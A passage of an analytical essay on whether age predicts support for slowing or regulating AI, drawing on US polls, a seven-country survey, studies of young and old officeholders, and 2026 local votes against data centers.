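### Who answers the polls

The three polls in which older people are clearly more cautious all used opt-in samples. In the polls that used random samples, younger people are about as cautious as older people, or more so.

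The two kinds of poll differ mainly in their results for young people. In the second YouGov poll, 32% of adults under 30 supported building data centers in their community and 50% opposed it, so supporters made up 39% of those who took a side. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, supporters made up about 10% of the under-30s who took a side. Among people over 30, the share was about 26% in the YouGov poll and roughly 19 to 23% in the Annenberg survey.

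Questions about jobs show the same pattern. A YouGov survey for CBS News (2026) found that 57% of people under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac University's poll found 81% among Generation Z, which covers almost the same ages. Yet both polls found 66% among older people (those 65 and over at CBS, baby boomers at Quinnipiac). Among young people, Pew Research Center (2026) found 73% and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found 75%, both closer to Quinnipiac's figure than to CBS's.

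Some members of opt-in panels rush through surveys for the payment or lie about their age, and survey researchers have found this most often among people who say they are young. Random answers move a lopsided result closer to an even split, which would make young people look less worried than they are. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but this may not have removed the problem.

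Careless answers probably aren't the whole explanation. Nearly three quarters of the young people who took a side would have had to answer at random to raise support for data centers from 10% to 39%. Opt-in panels probably also attract young people who like technology more than most people their age. Either way, the random samples are the better guide to young adults, and the 32-point age gap in the AI Policy Institute's survey is probably much too large.

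Differences in the makeup of the age groups explain little of that gap. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the youngest and oldest groups have almost the same party mix. Democrats make up 39% of the youngest group and 38% of the oldest, and Republicans make up 33% and 35%. Women, who worry more about AI than men, make up 61% of the oldest group and 49% of the youngest, but this accounts for only about two of the 32 points.

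### What the question brings to mind

The wording of the question also matters. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between excitement and concern, while Quinnipiac University asked about each separately. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Generation Z and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned. A young person who is both excited and worried counts as concerned in that poll but may answer "excited" or "neutral" in the AI Policy Institute's.

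The AI Policy Institute also asked several questions that mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or nuclear attacks. On these questions, older voters were the most supportive of government safety reviews. The mention of weapons doesn't explain the age gap, because the gap also appeared when a question compared AI to new drugs and named no weapons. On that question, 79% of the oldest group wanted a formal safety review before release, compared with 53% of the youngest.

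Young people worry more about some other effects of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, they were more likely than people aged 65 and over to expect AI to harm employment (69% against 50%), the environment (67% against 35%) and household utility costs (53% against 25%). A question about AI's overall effect, such as Pew's, may remind young people of these problems and so make them look more negative about AI.

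People of all ages worry about losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 77% of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, compared with 84% of all voters. But only 22% of Americans agreed in the second YouGov poll that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

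Worrying about jobs doesn't always mean wanting slower AI development. In the first YouGov poll, adults under 30 were the age group most worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, with 60% somewhat or very worried. Yet they were also the most likely to think the pace of AI development was about right. If this is not a quirk of the sample, many young people want their jobs protected more than they want AI companies to slow down.

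Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which would also mean a pause if companies cannot show this yet. A poll that finds most older people in favor of "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of whether they would vote for a pause.

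### People who are not sure

Older people more often say they have no opinion, which can create or hide an age gap. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% of the silent generation said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, about 20 points below any other generation. But 36% of the silent generation gave no answer, compared with 8% of Generation Z. Among people who did answer, the share who said the government was not doing enough was almost the same in every generation.

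| Generation | Gave no answer | Not enough, all respondents | Not enough, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 8% | 78% | 86% |
| Millennials | 8% | 75% | 82% |
| Generation X | 11% | 76% | 85% |
| Baby boomers | 15% | 74% | 87% |
| Silent generation | 36% | 55% | 86% |

Uncertainty also accounts for part of the age gap in Pew Research Center's survey. Of adults under 30, 48% expected AI to do mainly harm to society and 14% expected mainly good. Of those 65 and over, 35% expected mainly harm, 15% expected mainly good and 21% were not sure. Among people who expected one or the other, 77% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest expected harm, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 7.

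Offering "not sure" as an answer can change the share of people who say AI is moving too fast. The first YouGov poll did not offer it, and 71% said too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. In the second, about 12% gave none of these three answers, and the share saying too fast fell to 65%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Americans became more relaxed about AI in three weeks. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% chose "too quickly" and 16% were not sure.

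Undecided people could matter a great deal in an election. If most older people who are unsure about AI follow their party or a politician they trust, the age gap could shift quickly even if no one with a firm opinion changes their mind.

### Young people are changing their minds

The date of a poll matters because young people's views of AI have changed quickly. In 2024, Gallup found that 27% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good. The share rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, when it was 39% among all adults. The rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. Over the same period, the share of young adults who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

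Fox News found a similar change among voters. Balara reports that the share who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years overall, but by 13 points among those under 30. A 2024 poll would therefore probably have found young people less cautious than older people, even with a good random sample.

Older people can change their minds quickly too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 41% of people aged 65 and over opposed new data centers in their area. By summer, four months later, 57% did. Opposition among people under 30 rose from 58% to 70%. The increase among older people was about as large as the spring gap between the two age groups. Almost all the same people answered both times, so differences between the samples cannot explain much of the change.

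Annenberg's regulation question also shows that small age gaps can be unreliable. In spring, people aged 65 and over were 3 points more likely than people under 30 to say the government regulated too little. In summer, they were 4 points less likely. Each wave included only about 200 to 300 people in each of these groups, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size in either direction. People aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to want more regulation both times, so support for it didn't rise or fall steadily with age.

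These swings suggest that today's age gap is a poor basis for forecasts. Three years of polls also cannot separate the effects of aging from those of generation, as the research on Brexit shows. But an opinion that rises 20 points in two years among people under 30 is clearly not a fixed trait of youth or of one generation.

### Age compared with party

In most of the random samples, party matters more than age. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast. Annenberg's summer survey also found a 22-point party gap on regulation, while the widest gap between its age groups was 10 points. In Quinnipiac's poll, the party gap was 29 points. It narrows to about 22 points among people who gave an answer, still far wider than the gap of about 5 points between generations.

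In the opt-in polls, by contrast, the age gap is larger than the party gap. In the first YouGov poll, the age gap on pace was 15 points and the party gap was 9. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the age gap on concern was 32 points and the party gap was 9. These polls probably exaggerate the differences between young and old, so they are weak evidence that age matters more than party.

Some of the party gap may have little to do with AI, because Democrats who are asked whether "the government" regulates enough may be judging a Republican administration. When the AI Policy Institute asked about specific safeguards rather than the government's record, the parties barely differed. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

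But AP-NORC's question about pace didn't mention the government, and the gap in answers was still wide. President Trump had opposed calls for a slowdown, as Fortune notes, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. If so, a different Republican leader could narrow the gap.

A shift in party support may change the overall result no more than aging does. If 5% of the public switched from Republican to Democrat, AP-NORC's gap implies that the share saying AI is moving too fast would rise by just over one percentage point. If the first YouGov poll is right, that share would be about 2.4 points higher in an electorate eight years older. Annenberg's summer figures imply that support for more regulation would fall by about half a point.

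### A study of seven countries

Most of these polls compare age groups without adjusting for other differences between them, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) do adjust for them in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation, and the average answer was 5.3.

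Support for regulation rose with age. Compared with people aged 18 to 34, and with other traits equal, support was higher by

- 0.18 points at ages 35 to 49
- 0.45 points at ages 50 to 64
- 0.60 points at 65 and over

Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for country, gender, education, income, occupation, political ideology, trust in government and in technology companies, how much people knew about AI, and how risky they thought it was. The gap of 0.60 between the oldest and youngest is about as large as the gap between people with high and low incomes, or between those who see AI mostly as a risk and those who see it mostly as an opportunity. Ideology made no significant difference, unlike party in the American polls.

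These coefficients measure agreement that AI needs regulation, not how fast people want AI to develop. A person can want rules on fake videos or privacy without wanting AI companies to slow down. The 0.60 gap is also hard to interpret because it is adjusted for perceived risk. If older people support regulation partly because they think AI is more dangerous, the adjustment removes that part of the age difference. If they think AI is less dangerous, the gap would be smaller without the adjustment.

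Another result from the study is more closely related to pace. People chose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations that differed in their goal, who would write the rules, and whether they were national or international. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if its goal was safety rather than innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared this preference across groups with different ideologies and perceptions of risk, but not across age groups.

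The samples came from online panels, where the youngest respondents may again have been more likely to answer carelessly. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. If careless people's answers averaged 4, the middle of the scale, and careful people's averaged about 6, careless answers could explain the whole age gap only if they were 30 percentage points more common among the youngest than the oldest. That is a large difference, so at least some of the age gap is probably real. But the age analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data.

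At this rate, an electorate eight years older would score about a tenth of a point higher on the seven-point scale of support for regulation. Support varies much more between countries, from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

### Hope for medical progress

Bostrom's argument that older people should want AI sooner requires them to expect medical progress from it, and many do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, compared with 43% of people under 30. CBS News found that 79% of the oldest group and 65% of the youngest thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances.

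These answers are about research, and people can expect new discoveries without expecting to live longer because of them. Older people are no more hopeful than the young about AI in health care as a whole. In Quinnipiac's poll, 48% of baby boomers and 44% of Generation Z thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, compared with 33% of the silent generation.

Expecting medical benefits from AI doesn't seem to turn older people against regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected medical benefits and 73% said the government regulated AI too little. These shares add up to 136%, so at least 36% must have held both views. Therefore at least 57% of the older people who expected medical benefits, and probably more, also thought the government regulated AI too little.

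Bostrom's prediction could still be right, because regulation does not necessarily mean delay. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents that AI might add 20 years to their lives, then ask everyone how long companies should wait before releasing more powerful systems. If Bostrom is right, this information should shorten the preferred wait more for 80-year-olds than for 30-year-olds.

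### How the predictions compare with the polls

Polls offer limited support for the prediction that older people will want AI sooner. Older people were less cautious than the young in the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, but most people aged 65 and over still want more regulation or say AI is moving too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 9% of them wanted the government to focus on helping companies develop AI quickly, the lowest share in any age group.

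The opposite prediction, that older people will hold AI back, fits the opt-in polls and the seven-country study, but the reasons given in the economic models fit less well. In the model by Canton and his co-authors, resistance should grow as workers approach retirement and fall once they retire. Personal worry about jobs does fall at retirement. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64 and 8% of those 65 and over, most of whom no longer worked. But in both Annenberg surveys and in the AI Policy Institute's, people over 65 wanted at least as much regulation as people aged 50 to 64.

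Short time horizons don't explain older people's support for regulation any better. The AI Policy Institute found that the oldest voters were the most in favor of safety reviews, whereas short horizons should make them the least likely to support them.

In both Annenberg surveys, people under 30 opposed data centers more than people over 65 did. Older people were also much less likely to expect higher utility bills. If these findings are right, the older electorates that dominate local politics are slightly more favorable to data centers than the population as a whole, although most people over 65 now oppose them too.

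The evidence best supports the view that age is a weak predictor of what people want on the pace of AI, at least in the United States. The direction of the age gap differs between random samples, and in those that also report results by party, the party gap is usually much wider. This view still allows for a small age effect, and the seven-country study suggests that older people are somewhat more in favor of regulation when other traits are equal.

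Even a large age gap might not change which side has the majority. If the AI Policy Institute's figures are right, an electorate eight years older would add nearly 6 points to the 56% who are already more concerned than excited, and a younger electorate would still have far more concerned voters than excited ones. Aging could still affect how long a delay people want, but a respondent who says "too fast" could mean by a month or by twenty years, so pollsters would have to ask for a length of time to measure β.

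## Whether older officeholders decide differently, and whether voters constrain them

Age only weakly predicts what people want on AI, but the age of officeholders could still affect what governments do, because they have some freedom to follow their own judgment. Researchers have compared the decisions of younger and older mayors, councillors and heads of government on subjects other than AI.

### Comparing places after close elections

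Towns with young mayors differ from towns with old ones in many ways. In Japan, for example, they are larger and have younger residents. If they also spend more on child care, the reason may be their residents rather than their mayors. Comparing close elections is a way around this problem.

Suppose a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old run for mayor in each of 200 towns, and every race is decided by one or two percentage points. Rain or a late endorsement could have changed any of the results, so the towns where the younger candidate won should resemble the others in wealth, politics and the age of their residents. If child care spending then rises by 10% in the towns that elected the younger candidate and by 4% in the others, electing the younger candidate added about six percentage points to spending growth. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump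 in spending at the point where the younger candidate goes from barely losing to barely winning.

In *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (2024), Marshall counts more than a hundred published articles that use these designs to study politicians' traits. He argues that the designs cannot isolate a trait's effect, because the candidates differ in other ways even when the towns are alike. If many voters refuse to elect anyone over 75, a 78-year-old who still gets half the vote probably has some other strength, such as long experience, and that strength may be what changes policy.

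This problem is more serious for predicting how the present members will change as they get older than for predicting what a younger Congress would do, since younger members would bring their other traits with them.

### Italian mayors and the next election

In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano studied about 23,000 terms of Italian mayors, starting in 1998, and compared each town's budgets under mayors of different ages. They decided against a regression discontinuity design, and used close elections only as a check, for the reason Marshall gives. Older winners of close races had spent longer in elected office than younger winners, had less education, and were more often men and natives of the town.

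Younger and older mayors spent about the same over a full term, but at different times. In the year before an election, younger mayors raised spending on lasting projects such as roads and buildings by €7 to €8 per resident, roughly a tenth of the usual amount. Older mayors barely raised it. After close elections, the younger mayors' increase was €9 to €10.

All of these mayors could run again, and Alesina and colleagues think the younger ones were protecting their careers, because a mayor in their early forties may hope for decades in politics and higher office. A mayor ten years younger was about seven percentage points more likely to win re-election, compared with an average rate of 35%. The researchers found only weak signs that the extra spending won those votes. They also checked whether younger mayors were better at the job, but house prices were no higher under them and public services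 did not arrive any faster.

Younger mayors were the ones who timed their budgets for the next election, although the remaining-years argument implies that they would be more patient than older ones. On AI, ambition might make younger politicians more responsive to the public, most of whom think AI is moving too fast. They could favor visible steps, such as announcing a freeze on data centers shortly before an election, whatever they privately expect from AI.

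### Child care in Japan and Bavaria

For *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter*, McClean (2023) collected data on 12,191 candidates in 6,371 Japanese mayoral elections between 2006 and 2019. The median mayor was 62 when elected, and about one in ten was under 50.

McClean compared towns where a mayoral candidate under 50 narrowly beat an older one with towns where the younger candidate narrowly lost. The two candidates were 19 years apart on average. Electing the younger one raised the child welfare spending that mayors control by about 36%, or roughly $190 per child, and did not reduce spending on the elderly. Spending set largely by national rules did not change, which suggests that the mayors caused the increase.

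The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 6% to 74%. Across all 6,371 elections, McClean found that mayors under 50 raised this spending by only about 7%. That estimate accounts less well for hidden differences between towns, but it is a reason not to expect every young mayor to raise spending by a third.

The next table shows how the effect varied with the kind of mayor, spending and electorate.

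| Comparison | Effect of a mayor under 50 on child welfare spending |
|---|---|
| Younger candidate has children | +55% |
| Younger candidate has no children | +22% |
| Long-term investment, such as daycare centers | +100% |
| Short-term spending, such as subsidies | −23% |
| Median voter under 50 | +21% |
| Median voter 50 or over | +56% |

The shift from subsidies to buildings suggests that younger mayors think further ahead. In McClean's interviews, they talked about the next 20 or 30 years, while older mayors talked about what they could achieve in one term. But the younger mayors also issued bonds to pay for construction, which leaves part of the bill to later taxpayers. The mayors' family lives mattered too. One had struggled to find daycare for a child. It is hard to think of an experience that would shape a politician's view of how fast companies should train AI models as directly.

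Younger mayors did not seem to be courting younger voters. Their effect was larger where the median voter was 50 or over, though that difference could be due to chance. Older voters still set some limits. One young mayor told McClean about asking older residents to accept less welfare so that children could have more. The residents objected so strongly that the mayor found the money elsewhere.

Baskaran and colleagues studied 1,145 council elections in 355 Bavarian municipalities. Bavarians vote for individual candidates on party lists, and several candidates from one party often finish nearly tied for its last seats. If two candidates aged 40 or under and two older ones compete for two such seats, one of the younger pair should win on average, but sometimes both do and sometimes neither does. The researchers used this chance variation to measure the effect of having more young councillors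 than expected.

When the share of councillors aged 40 or under was ten percentage points higher (only one or two people on a typical council of 16), social spending rose by 0.7 percentage points as a share of the budget, from an average of 8.5%. Child care accounted for the increase. Councils with more young members also provided slightly more child care places, but not more staff.

These young councillors seem to have worked by persuading their colleagues, since they had no greater effect where there were enough of them to swing votes. They mattered most in small councils and in councils with few women, where perhaps nobody else had raised the subject. In councils larger than the median, they had no clear effect on child care spending, so it is risky to apply the result to the 435-member US House. A president who can change export controls by order is more like a Japanese mayor, so the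 president's age may matter more for AI than the average age of Congress.

The spending data offer only weak support for the idea that older voters constrain young politicians. In Bavaria, young councillors had less effect on child care spending where more residents were 50 or over, but this result is statistically significant only by a loose standard. The same test for total social spending narrowly misses that standard, and the Japanese estimates go in the opposite direction.

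### Forests and wars

Protecting a forest resembles slowing AI more than building daycare centers does, because a town gives up income now to prevent harm that may be decades away. In *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy*, Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra (2023) studied elections in the Brazilian Amazon where a candidate from the youngest fifth narrowly won or lost. Towns lost an average of 0.76% of their forest a year. Electing the young candidate cut this by 0.56 percentage points, or about three quarters, without a clear effect on the local economy.

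Dahis and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared races by which candidate was the younger of the two, whatever their ages. If young mayors protected the forest more because they had more years ahead of them, a 50-year-old who beats a 60-year-old should also protect it more, just as a 30-year-old who beats a 40-year-old should. The researchers conclude that the young mayors differ because their generation learned more about climate change at school. This would be a cohort effect, but the evidence is indirect, since anything else that sets the youngest politicians apart, such as having small children, could produce the same pattern.

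National leaders also have to consider what rival countries will do, and research on leaders' ages and military conflict has produced opposite results. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), Horowitz, Stam and Rose McDermott examined more than 100,000 pairs of countries between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes, but the pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where power rests with one ruler.

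Countries do not choose their leaders at random, however. A public that expects a war may prefer an older, more experienced leader, and then older leaders would be in office during more conflicts without having caused them. To address this, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, studied close national elections between candidates of very different ages. Countries that narrowly elected the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential democracies where the president's party also controlled the legislature.

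For democracies, the second study is more convincing because it compares countries that could easily have ended up with the other leader. But the older candidates may have differed from the younger ones in experience as well as age. The findings on military disputes also may not apply to a technological race, since an older president might be slower to threaten China but just as determined to build AI first.

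### What national politicians have done about AI

American politicians of about the same age have taken opposite positions on AI. The table lists some prominent examples.

| Politician | Born | Party | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 1941 | Independent, votes with Democrats | Introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centers |
| Joe Biden | 1942 | Democrat | Ordered developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, October 2023 |
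| Donald Trump | 1946 | Republican | Revoked Biden's order, January 2025 |
| Richard Blumenthal | 1946 | Democrat | Proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI, September 2025 |
| Marsha Blackburn | 1952 | Republican | Co-sponsored the amendment that protected state AI laws, July 2025 |
| Ted Cruz | 1970 | Republican | Championed a ban on state AI rules, 2025 |
| Josh Hawley | 1979 | Republican | Proposed the testing bill with Blumenthal |
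| JD Vance | 1984 | Republican | Warned against heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, February 2025 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 1989 | Democrat | Introduced the moratorium bill with Sanders |

Trump and Blumenthal were born four months apart. Trump, at 78, revoked the AI order that Biden had issued at 80. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that all three had a strong personal reason to want AI quickly, but only Trump acted as if he wanted that, and he may have had quite different reasons. The two main bills for slowing AI each paired a senator born in the 1940s with a much younger colleague.

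Sanders talks about younger people's futures more than his own. In The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, he describes people who fear that AI will leave their children without jobs or take away their privacy. He says opponents of data centers include conservatives, progressives and moderates.

Party separates these nine politicians better than age does. Everyone who favored speed is a Republican, though Blackburn and Hawley show that the party is divided. A handful of well-known politicians can show that old politicians disagree, but can't rule out an average effect of age. To test for one, researchers could compare members of Congress from the same party and check whether older ones sponsor more bills to restrict AI. Baskaran and colleagues made a similar comparison in Norway's parliament and found that younger members talked more about child care and schools,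 while older members of the same party talked more about health care.

The Senate's 99–1 vote of July 2025 cannot replace such a study, because one dissenter among 100 senators can create a gap of at most two percentage points between the older and younger halves. The majority included Chuck Grassley, who was 91, and Jon Ossoff, who was 38.

The vote is also a poor record of what senators wanted. Cruz voted to remove the ban he had championed, after a compromise over it failed. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the larger budget bill, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

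It was not clearly a vote to slow AI, either. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, wanted states to be able to act on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. She also hoped for a federal framework that would accelerate American leadership in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The result shows that almost no senator of any age would publicly defend the ban once it was going to lose.

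### Why public concern has had little effect on national policy

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, while the federal government has mostly favored speed since Trump returned to office. One reason is that few people vote on AI, and voters seem to constrain politicians most on issues they pay attention to. McClean describes a study of the US House by Curry and Haydon, which found that on obscure issues, older representatives were slightly more likely than younger ones to introduce bills that helped seniors. On prominent issues, the number of seniors in the district mattered instead.

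If the same is true of AI, an officeholder's own views would probably count for more on testing standards or chip exports, which few voters follow. Voters would probably have more influence over data centers, which they can see and which may raise their electricity bills. So the age of officeholders could matter most for the technical rules that affect the most powerful models.

Party loyalty also protects politicians from voters who disagree with them on AI. A Republican voter who wants slower AI development would usually have to support a Democrat to punish a Republican incumbent, and so vote against their own views on taxes and immigration. Primaries let people replace a politician without switching parties, but few people vote in them, and those who do are older on average than the electorate as a whole.

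Data centers may be an exception. Cohen (2026) argues in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that opposing data centers could help Democrats win support in rural and urban areas, and in red and blue ones. If both parties competed for these voters, people would no longer have to choose between their party and their opinion on AI.

Lobbying can also weaken voters' influence, but the fight over a proposed ban on state AI laws shows its limits. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). They lost to a coalition that included many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators. These officials were defending their own powers, which gave them a reason to organize that ordinary voters lack.

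Companies usually have an easier task, since they can keep developing AI unless Congress passes a law against it. The White House also has other ways to get what it wants. In December 2025, five months after the Senate vote, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Rivalry with China gives politicians another reason to resist public pressure. Voters may want the whole world to slow down and still worry about what would happen if only their own country did. American voters cannot control what China does, so a president can agree that AI is moving too fast and still refuse to slow it. However, large majorities choose careful development even when a pollster mentions China. The rivalry therefore seems to influence national leaders more than the public.

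Both sides can also use the argument. After his proposed ban on state rules failed, Cruz named China among those who had hated it. Cantwell, who had helped defeat the ban, spoke of American leadership.

AI companies make many of the decisions that set AI's pace, including how much to spend on the next model, how long to test it and when to release it. Their leaders are much younger than the typical senator. Sam Altman of OpenAI was born in 1985 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 1983. Both answer to investors and boards, and the public can influence them only indirectly, as customers or through new laws.

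### Data centers on the ballot

In November 2026, some Americans voted on part of the AI industry. Ballots in ten states included 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Political Wire also quotes Bloomberg as reporting that only one town voted in favor of data centers.

Electricity costs were a major concern. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions land use, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes pollution and the work of Black environmental organizers, who had fought such projects for years. Many of the voters might have opposed any large, noisy building that used as much power,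 so the results do not show how many wanted slower AI.

These measures show that an old electorate can vote for restrictions. The median midterm voter is typically in their mid-fifties, and the measures passed almost everywhere. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, majorities of both the youngest and the oldest adults opposed new data centers in their area, so a younger electorate would probably have produced the same results in most cases.

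Age could still have affected the margins. The Stuttgart results suggest that the restrictions won by more in towns with older residents, while Annenberg's survey suggests they won by slightly less in those towns. Any comparison of towns would have to account for the fact that such measures reach the ballot mainly where residents have already organized against a project.

Two weeks after midterms in which data centers were a major issue, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Alesina and colleagues would expect this from ambitious politicians, but the election had already shown that the position was popular, so older politicians had as much reason to support it.

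A federal moratorium would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Without either, voters can affect data center construction mainly through towns and states. A company that loses a vote in one town can try another, which delays it but may not reduce total computing power by much. A state can close off many more sites at once. New York has passed a moratorium on new data centers, and fourteen other states have considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour. If several large states followed New York, companies would have to build in the remaining states or abroad, and a shortage of sites with enough electricity could slow AI development.
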